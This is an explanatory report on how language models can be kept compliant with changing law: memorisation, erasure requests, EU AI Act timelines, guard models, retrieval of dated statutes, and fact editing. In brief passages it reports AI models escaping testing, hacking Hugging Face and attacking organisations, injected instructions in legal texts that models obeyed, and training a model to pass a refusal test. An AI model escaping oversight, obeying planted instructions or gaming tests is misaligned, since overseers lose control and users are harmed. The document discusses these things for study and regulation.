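# Keeping language models compliant with changing regulation, including mandated forgetting

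## What does it mean for a language model to comply with the law?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do many tools for legal research, customer service and programming. Laws on privacy, copyright and artificial intelligence apply to these products, and legislatures, courts and regulators keep changing those laws while the products are in use. Compliance means that the model, the product around it and the organisation behind it all meet the rules in force at the time. For most software this is manageable, because an engineer can find the outdated rule in the program and edit it. An engineer can't do this with a language model, because nobody wrote its contents as rules that can be found and edited.

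### From training text to a working product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In pre-training, they feed the text to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets its strength. The network predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. It produces a set of weights, and the documents remain in the developer's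 files.

After pre-training, a model only continues the text it receives. Developers then post-train it to answer questions. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises others. Like pre-training, post-training changes the model's weights, but it uses far less computation. Behaviours such as declining a dangerous request come largely from post-training.

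Users rarely interact with a model alone. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A deployed system usually includes filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and written instructions that the provider (the organisation that develops the model and makes it available) attaches to every conversation. It may also include a search tool, which looks up documents and gives their text to the model along with the user's question. With such a tool, the provider can keep answers current by updating the stored documents, without changing the model's weights.

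### Memorisation, and the missing record

Training mostly leaves general patterns in the weights, such as grammar, associations between words and the usual structure of a lease, but some passages survive almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. When they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced nearly the whole book. The text can only have come from the weights. Storing training text in the weights in a form that lets the model reproduce it, exactly or nearly, is called memorisation. Most of the models did not memorise most of the books, in whole or in part.

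Researchers treat such output as a sign of storage rather than luck because of how probabilities multiply. The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Even if every correct token had a probability of 90%, the model would produce a 50-token passage exactly only about 0.5% of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005), and a 100-token passage about 0.003% of the time. For prose that a model has never processed, the probability per token is usually well below 90%, so long exact matches should almost never happen.

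However, reproducing a passage does not prove that a model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot will repeat a passage on request whether or not the passage was in its training data. The paper instead tests whether a model produces training passages with a higher probability than similar passages that cannot have been in its training data. On ten-token snippets of Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B completed unseen text about 24% as often as training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent hits occurred because the text was predictable. The comparison can also detect memorisation that querying the model would miss. For Llama 3.1 70B, some passages from books could count as memorised at probabilities as low as 10<sup>-27</sup>, far too low for the model to produce them in any realistic number of attempts. A model's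 weights may therefore still contain a person's data even if a provider queries the model about that person and gets nothing back.

Such data is harder to delete from a language model than from a database. A database stores each fact in its own place, so a clerk can find a customer's row and erase it without changing the others. Search engines, over which the European "right to be forgotten" first arose, use an index of pages and can drop a link from the results for a name. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) observes that a language model has no such index and instead predicts words. Each training passage slightly changed many of the model's weights, and each weight carries traces of many passages. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL,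 describes each item's contribution as "diffuse" and notes that methods for tracing it are still being researched.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that engineers can search and edit a training dataset much as they would a database, but cannot cleanly locate and remove one item from a model's weights. Engineers can train a new model on the edited dataset, but this is very expensive. The dataset also doesn't show what a model has stored about a person, so finding out requires examining the model. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Models in the dark* that a model may fail to memorise a given item, and may also generate claims about a person that no training document contained, by inference or fabrication.

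### Four places where a rule can apply

A legal rule can apply to the training data, to the weights, to the outputs, or to the provider's paperwork and conduct.

Rules about training data govern which texts a provider may collect and copy, and how carefully it must check them. Rules apply to the weights when the law treats them as containing something protected. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, because people can extract it. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a book may itself be an infringing copy under copyright law, and that a court could order it destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. Rules about outputs cover what users read, such as a false accusation, a copied chapter or a wrong statement of the law. The remaining rules apply more to people than to software, and may require providers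 to keep logs, write documentation, arrange human oversight and answer complaints on time.

Marino and Lane (2026) note in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that the European Union's AI Act alone covers matters from training data to logging practices. They say that restoring compliance can mean editing code, data, models or documentation. Fixing one of these does not necessarily fix the others. If a provider deletes a newspaper article from its dataset, the weights of the finished model do not change. If it adds a filter that blocks the article's text, users no longer get the text, but the weights may still hold it. A provider can also be in breach because it lacks a required log, even if the model's outputs are faultless.

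### Three kinds of change

Changes in the law, or in the circumstances to which the law applies, put quite different demands on a provider.

Some new rules limit a model's outputs. Suppose a legislature forbids chatbots from naming children involved in criminal cases. The provider would have to stop the system from producing the names, most obviously with filters, new instructions or further post-training, but it might still be lawful for the weights to hold them. Stopping an output without removing the influence of the underlying data is suppression, and it may be enough to comply with a rule like this.

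Sometimes the facts or law that a model should state change, as when a tax threshold rises or a court overturns a precedent. The old information is then out of date, but it is still lawful to hold and often necessary, since disputes about last year's events are usually decided under last year's law. The provider needs the system to give the version that applies to the date in question.

A provider can also lose permission to use certain data, because a licence expires, a person withdraws consent, or someone successfully objects to the use of their details. The model's outputs may be accurate and may never have bothered anyone. The problem is the use of the data, so this kind of change raises the question of removal, meaning any attempt to make a model lose or withhold something it has learned. Bogen and colleagues warn against treating data deletion and output control as the same task, since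 a person's request to delete training data might have nothing to do with what the model outputs. Deleting data may also fail to prevent an unwanted output. A provider could retrain a model without any copyrighted images of Spiderman and it might still draw something very like him, because models generalise beyond their training examples.

### An invented case: the tenancy chatbot

A German company runs a chatbot for tenants. The company is hypothetical, but the statute in this example is real. In autumn 2024 the company finished training its own model on statutes, court reports and news pages. It has added an output filter, instructions that limit the chatbot to housing matters, and a search tool that draws on a store of statutes and news reports. In January 2025 the company faces two problems.

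Section 574b of the German Civil Code sets out how a tenant must object to a notice of termination. Until the end of 2024, the tenant had to send a letter signed by hand; since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built a test question on this amendment in *Asking For An Old Friend*. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and emails an objection ten days later, but the landlord rejects it because it lacks a signature. The landlord would have been right under the earlier text but is now wrong. A model trained on the earlier text is liable to give the landlord's answer, and a tenant who believes it may abandon a valid objection.

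This problem appears in the outputs, and the natural fix is to add the new wording to the company's document store. The weights can keep the old wording, since nobody has asked the company to remove it. The company still needs the old rule to answer a tenant who asks about an objection emailed in December 2024. Prior and colleagues treat applying a newer provision to older facts as a separate error, which they call recency bias. The store should therefore keep both versions, each with its dates.

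The other problem is an erasure request. Ms Adler was evicted from her flat in 2016, and a local news site reported it. The company's software collected the page for training. The chatbot now recounts the story when given her name, and she asks the company to erase her data. Under data protection law, the company is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, so she is right to send the request there.

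The company first has to find out where the story comes from. The CNIL notes that people can easily blame the model for something a search tool fetched. If the article is in the document store, the company can delete it there in minutes. If the model has memorised the article, deleting the copies in the store and the training dataset doesn't change the weights, so the company must consider retraining, another method of removal, or a filter. The model may also have pieced together a plausible eviction story from other people's cases without having memorised the article.

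So the amended statute mainly concerns outputs, while Ms Adler's request can touch all four places. Compliance also includes how the company replies to her. It must in principle answer within a month, and the French guidance, which interprets the same EU regulation that applies in Germany, recommends telling her whether the company took her request to be about the training data or the model. None of this settles how much she can legally insist on.

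### Compliant on one day and not the next

Compliance depends on the system, the rules in force and how people use the system, and a change in any of them can end it. The tenancy chatbot's answer that an objection needs a signed letter was correct on 31 December 2024 but wrong for any objection sent from 1 January 2025, even though the chatbot's weights, instructions and filter stayed the same. Ms Adler's request is similar, because the company may have held the article lawfully until the day she objected.

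People can start using a model differently without any event that a lawyer would notice. If landlords began pasting applicants' details into the chatbot and asking which one to accept, the same model would be doing work that nobody had assessed, and stricter rules might apply to it. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) calls the belief that a system remains compliant because it once passed an assessment "compliance fiction". The paper proposes continuous monitoring by a panel of small language models that score outputs against legal criteria. So far the diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy, since the four models Dussert tried agreed with the reference answers on 49 annotated cases only between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time.

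In practice, the system usually changes too. Marino and Lane argue that it will often have changed by the time human reviewers finish assessing it, and they want software to take over both the inspection and the repair. They offer a blueprint but no working example. Providers also withdraw models outright. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how long fairness audits stay valid, found that providers' promised notice periods range from none to six months. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down one version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. An auditor who returns after a year may no longer be able to test the same model.

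## Which rules apply to a released model, and how do they change?

Several laws apply to a language model after its release. A company that offers one in Europe must follow copyright law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), both of which predate chatbots, as well as the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The AI Act is the clearest example of how rules come to apply to a model already in use. Its duties begin on different dates and depend partly on when the provider released the model, and the EU has already amended them once.

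### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them. The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every such provider must document the model, give certain information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties continue after release, since Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep the documentation up to date.

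Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Such risks include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

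None of these duties requires a provider to remove particular data from the weights. Removal could still be the practical way to meet one of them, for instance if a model kept giving usable instructions for making a pathogen and every filter failed to block them.

### From dialogue to recall

For the first year, the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its AI Office instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes as a first tool of choice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it (stop its further supply), or recall it from customers who already have it.

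Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm summary in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover up to €500 million, while a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission can fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

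The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives evaluators broad formal powers of access. They may ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens proceedings for a fine. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply.

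### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what counts as adequate risk reduction or a sufficient copyright policy. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies some of the detail. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

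The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content. A filter can be enough to keep this promise, since it only requires suppressing those outputs.

Signing the code does not establish that a provider complies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in its preamble that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Official technical standards do give that presumption, so a company that follows one counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may still use the code to demonstrate compliance with their duties. Meta has the same duties but must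 demonstrate compliance in some other way.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case explained in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The proposed amendments to the GDPR were not law in early December 2026.

The AI strand did postpone some rules. Those for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to put machine-readable marks on generated content.

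The European Parliament and Council did not change the AI Act's dates for general-purpose models. The starting date remains 2 August 2025, and Article 111(3) still gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before that start into line. The delay to the high-risk rules also did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the delay was still under negotiation.

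The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on marketing AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, possible safeguards include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, and filtering outputs, and providers may still develop the underlying technical capability. So a provider can comply even with an outright ban through suppression, if the suppression is reliable.

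The Omnibus makes a narrow change to data protection. A new Article 4a lets providers of any AI model process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Apart from this article and an existing one on supervised test environments, the AI Act leaves the GDPR as it was. The Omnibus therefore did not change the right to erasure. Data protection authorities interpret how that right applies to trained models in their own guidance.

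The planned GDPR changes could matter more. Member governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and make AI training easier. Two weeks before the announcement, Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart, and reported that campaign groups were attacking the training clause as a blanket permission. Muna Turki still described the GDPR changes as planned in a 17 November article that netzpolitik.org lists under *Digitaler Omnibus*.

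### A model released in June 2025

Suppose an American company released a large general-purpose model in the EU in June 2025. Training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the company uses it to run its own chatbot that produces text and images.

| Date | What the company must satisfy |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The GDPR, copyright law, and the AI Act's first bans, which had applied since February 2025 |
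| 2 August 2025 | Nothing new for this model; the duties start for general-purpose models released from this day on |
| 2 August 2026 | The chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI. The Commission gains its powers over models, but this model's own duties are not yet due |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on generated text and images; safeguards against the newly banned material |
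| 2 August 2027 | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, plus the testing, risk, security and incident duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for any new recruitment tool or similar system that the company builds on the model |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for new AI safety components in regulated products |

If the same company released a second model in September 2025, that model has been subject to the full set of model duties since its release, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Two models on the same website can therefore have compliance dates almost two years apart. High-risk systems already on the market when their rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

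The company may not have to rebuild the June model to meet the 2027 deadline. The Commission accepted in its July 2025 guidelines that providers of older models need not retrain them, or remove data from them, where they cannot redo past steps or where recovering the information would be a disproportionate burden. Those providers must disclose and justify the gaps. Under the guidelines, later development by the same provider also counts as part of the same model's life, which suggests that fine-tuning in 2026 would not by itself turn the June model into a new one. This relief applies only to duties under the AI Act. A request like Ms Adler's comes under the GDPR, and the company would have to answer it within the usual month.

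### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's first large test under these powers concerns events in the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

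At the end of August, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mostly companies with which it had no informal contact. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests too.

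*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, however, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence under Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, but the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

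The wording allows both readings. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which could describe these tests because the models reached real companies. But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory, and an escape is not deliberate. Much may depend on whether each model was already on sale when it escaped, since the exemption ends at release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can police a released model but has little authority over the tests that come before release.

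### China and the United States

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal output, which includes much political speech, must stop it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to train the model so that the output did not recur, and the final text dropped the deadline but kept training as a remedy. Chinese law therefore comes closer than the AI Act to regulating what a model's weights contain.

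The United States has no general federal statute on AI models, so much of the new law comes from the states. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation of their training data, including for systems released as far back as January 2022. The state's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Federal agencies also rely on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has used its consumer protection powers to order companies to delete models.

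As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None would override stronger state laws, so a provider would answer to a federal regulator as well as state ones.

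### Why changes are hard to absorb

Part of the difficulty is timing. The EU published the Omnibus, which delayed high-risk duties by more than a year, on 24 July 2026, nine days before they were due to begin. Companies that had gambled on a delay came out ahead of those that had already spent money preparing for August, which is a bad incentive to wait again before the next deadline.

Detailed guidance has also tended to come at the last minute or late. The Commission published the Code of Practice about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the Commission was still collecting comments on its draft procedure for evaluations and fines in April 2026. It published the final version twelve days before its enforcement powers began. The scientific panel meant to warn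 the AI Office about systemic risks formally started work in August 2025 but first met about a year later. The European Parliament and Council cited delays with standards and national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Engineers who have to choose a training method months before release cannot wait for this guidance.

A provider can run one filter in China and another in France, but it usually serves the same weights in both. It can therefore limit a rule about outputs to the country that requires it, while removing information from the weights changes the model for everyone, including people in countries where the information is lawful and useful. This gives a provider facing conflicting demands a strong reason to suppress information rather than remove it, whatever the merits of removal.

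A model is hardest to keep compliant once other people have copies of it. Meta and others publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. If the Commission ordered a recall, the original provider could take down its own files but could not remove copies on other people's computers, or correct them when a rule changed. Responsibility does not automatically pass to whoever holds a copy. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Omnibus partly addresses this in its new ban, where the corrective steps expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, including whether it was open source.

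### Flexible standards or fixed technical rules

A flexible standard sets an aim and leaves the method open. The Omnibus, for example, requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in line with the state of the art. When someone finds a way round today's filters, the standard requires better ones without new legislation. Fixed numbers go out of date faster. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations misses models it was meant to cover.

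Fixed rules let a provider know before release whether its model will pass. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, providers should sample at least 300 questions that a model ought to refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. They should also check that it refuses no more than 5% of harmless questions. An engineer can run that test in an afternoon. But a provider can train its model to pass the test and change little else, and it is hard to say whether a test score can establish legal compliance at all.

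Flexible standards also need a regulator with enough skilled staff to judge what is reasonable for each model. Lawfare cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office that has to decide what is "adequate" will tend to rely on what the companies tell it. That is a good reason to set specific rules wherever this can be done easily, such as for deadlines, incident reports, the contents of documentation and evaluators' access. The choice of safeguard is less suited to specific rules, because a statute that prescribed one method of filtering or removal would probably stay in force after the evidence had stopped supporting that method.

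## How can a released model be made to follow a new rule, and does it follow it?

A provider can respond to a new rule without changing the model's weights by rewriting the system's instructions, giving a guard model the new policy, or adding the new law to the documents that a search tool consults. It can also change the weights, either by training the model further or by editing single facts. The amended tenancy statute is a good test for all five methods because the answer depends on the date of the objection. An email has been enough since 1 January 2025, but earlier objections needed a signed letter.

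### Rewriting the instructions

The quickest change is to the system's written instructions. The tenancy company could add two sentences that state the old and new requirements with their dates. An employee can make or undo this change in minutes. The model needs no further training and only has to process the extra text with each question.

This works for a handful of rules, but legislatures change far more law than anyone could list in a set of instructions. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) counted 1,031 Acts that Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002, 55% of which amended or repealed earlier ones. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) found that the main French tax code has 3,696 articles in 21,040 successive versions, including 94 versions of the article on tax-exempt income.

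Models also don't always follow their instructions. In *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), a small model, Ministral-8B, scored 57.3% on a standard test of whether models obey explicit instructions. Larger and newer models do better, but an instruction only makes an output more or less probable. The model also receives the user's text alongside the provider's instructions, and that text can contain instructions of its own. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) hid a hostile instruction in the facts of legal cases, and five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) obeyed it between 73% and 96% of the time.

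### Giving a guard model the new policy

A guard model is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs against a written policy. Older safety classifiers do a similar job but aren't given the policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns from the labels what the policy prohibits. When the policy changes, the developers have to retrain the classifier.

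Newer guard models receive the policy text along with the content they judge, so a provider can change the rule by editing the text. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, which returns a verdict and its reasoning. DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and Capital One, works similarly.

To train DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Other models then wrote conversations in which a company's chatbot followed or broke a policy. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models judge best that way. DynaGuard was trained on the harder task of judging a conversation against the whole policy at once. The test used 543 carefully written examples with rules not found in the training data.

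The largest version of DynaGuard achieved an F1 score of 73.1, on a scale from 0 to 100 where a score is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, a general model, scored 70.1, and Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 13.1. A guard that reads policies can therefore enforce rules that were not in its training data, though with many mistakes. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard for AI agents, still misjudged more than a quarter of the cases in the same test a year later.

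The tenancy company could give its guard the rule "Do not tell a tenant that an objection sent on or after 1 January 2025 needs a handwritten signature." The guard would check each answer before the tenant received it, and would have to work out from the conversation when the tenant sent the objection. It could only block wrong answers, so the chatbot would still need a source for the right one. DynaGuard can help a little by explaining each violation so that the chatbot can try again. With this feedback, Ministral-8B's score on the instruction test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

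Guard models that reason about a policy are slow and use a lot of computation. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computation in some of its recent launches. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy text. A trained classifier may therefore be better for a rule that will stay the same for years.

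Accuracy can also depend on a policy's length and the order of its rules. In Hoover and colleagues' tests, the general model Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) shuffled the rules in a set of policies without changing any of them, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. A company that inserts a new rule into an existing list could therefore change verdicts on matters unrelated to that rule.

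### Retrieving the law in force

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model uses a search tool to find relevant text in a document store when it answers a question. It can draw on an amended statute as soon as the provider adds the new text to the store. In the Thai tests by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, answering a question with a search tool cost between $0.001 and $1.74, depending on the model.

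When search tools fail, they most often find the right section in the wrong version of the law. Most of them convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Successive versions of a statute often differ by a single figure, so their embeddings are almost identical. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A search for "corporate tax rate" matches all five versions about equally well.

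Cymbler and colleagues describe four ways this goes wrong. The most common error is returning today's law for a question about the past. The tool may also return a version that the legislature has passed but is not yet in force. If asked for an article "as it stood before" some reform, it may pick the current version or an arbitrary old one. If asked to compare the law before and after a reform, it may return only one of the two versions.

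Besides storing every version with its dates, the system therefore has to filter by date before it searches. In the system that Prior and colleagues built for German law, a simple pattern-matching program extracts the date of the events from the question, and the system discards every version not in force on that date. The language model names the statute that applies, and a search picks the most relevant paragraphs from what is left. The model would receive only the new wording of Section 574b for an objection emailed on 20 February 2025, and only the old wording for one emailed in December 2024.

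Someone has to keep such a store up to date, which is difficult. Legislatures often publish an amendment as a list of instructions, such as to replace certain words in a sentence, and someone has to apply these to the old text. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. Language models aren't yet reliable enough to apply amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models produced the exact amended text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. It also cites evidence that outdated documents can overturn answers a model would otherwise have got right, so a store that isn't kept up to date may be worse than none.

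A statute's effect can also change without a change in wording, when a court interprets it differently. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) identifies this as the kind of legal change over time that retrieval systems handle worst, because a ruling may bind only some courts or apply only to certain kinds of case. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a partial solution for Chinese law, in which a model learns to search statutes by date and combine this with a web search for judicial interpretations and commentary.

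### Training the model further

The provider can also train the model on the new rule. OpenAI does this with its own safety policies, using a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the text of the policies and practises reasoning about them. Every copy of the trained model then includes the rule, so the provider doesn't have to supply it with each question. But each time the policy changes, the provider has to prepare examples, train the model again and retest it, since training on one subject can change its behaviour on others.

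For the tenancy statute, the main danger is that learning the new law overwrites what the model knows about the old one. A model that has learned that an email is enough may also give that answer about December 2024. Prior and colleagues describe two research systems that try to prevent this. ChronosLex trains on legal texts in chronological order and adds techniques that limit forgetting. LexTempus freezes the main weights and adds small adapter modules when the language of the law shifts. A separate component picks the modules that suit the period of the question. Both systems can adapt only after the new law has appeared in their training data, so neither helps on the day a statute takes effect.

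The opposite can also happen, and the model may keep applying the old law after the training. It may have read years of commentary, court reports and forum posts about the signed letter, but only a few pages on the amendment. Prior and colleagues point to a similar finding in medicine, where models repeated outdated advice because older literature dominated their training data.

Training on a country's language and law does not reliably improve legal answers either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared several Thai and Southeast Asian adaptations with their base models, giving each model a search tool and scoring its answers from 0 to 10. The smaller version of SEA-LION scored 2.50, up from 1.66 for its base model, but the larger version scored 2.94, down from 3.31. OpenThai 2.0 27B scored 5.10, against 5.48 for its base model. The developers were not trying to teach a single amendment,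 so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that providers should measure the effect of legal training before relying on it.

### Editing single facts in the weights

Fact editing aims to change one fact in a model without fully retraining it. The best-known methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "tenant's objection", "required form" and "signed letter". They then adjust a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new object when prompted with the subject and relation.

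One such method, ROME, treats a single layer of the network as a lookup table. It replaces the layer's weights *W* with new weights *W*′ for which *W*′*k* = *v*, where *k* is the layer's internal representation of the subject and *v* is a representation that leads the model to state the new object. ROME chooses *W*′ to disturb the other entries in the table as little as possible. This takes far less computation than a training run. *LeKUBE* (2024), a benchmark for updating legal knowledge, applied ROME to changed Chinese statutes. It also applied KN, which looks for the individual neurons that hold a fact, and Self-Edit, in which the model writes questions and answers about the new statute and then trains on them.

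Researchers usually judge an edit by three criteria, which *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) sets out. Reliability means the model gives the new answer, generalisation means it still does so when someone rephrases the question, and locality means unrelated answers stay the same. In the tenancy case, locality would mean the model still answers that a landlord's own notice of termination needs a signature. Some benchmarks also test whether an edit carries through to connected facts. For example, a tenant may not ask about the required form, but whether it is worth replying to a landlord who has rejected an emailed objection, and the answer depends on the rule about form.

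Editing suits facts that have one correct value at a time, such as the name of a head of government, but it is a poor fit for statutes. The tenancy chatbot needs two values for the same fact, one for each period, and a simple edit replaces one with the other. A provider would also have to edit the model for each changed provision, check the consequences, and repeat the work for every new version of the model. Adding a dated paragraph to a document store is easier, and a lawyer can read the result.

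### How often models state outdated law

Models without a search tool do very badly on new amendments. Prior and colleagues asked two models 115 questions about German provisions that had changed after the models' training data ended. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better. Neither model ever gave fully correct reasoning. The models mostly applied the old law with confidence, though Claude declined to answer 22 times, as its instructions allowed when it lacked information. ChatGPT never declined.

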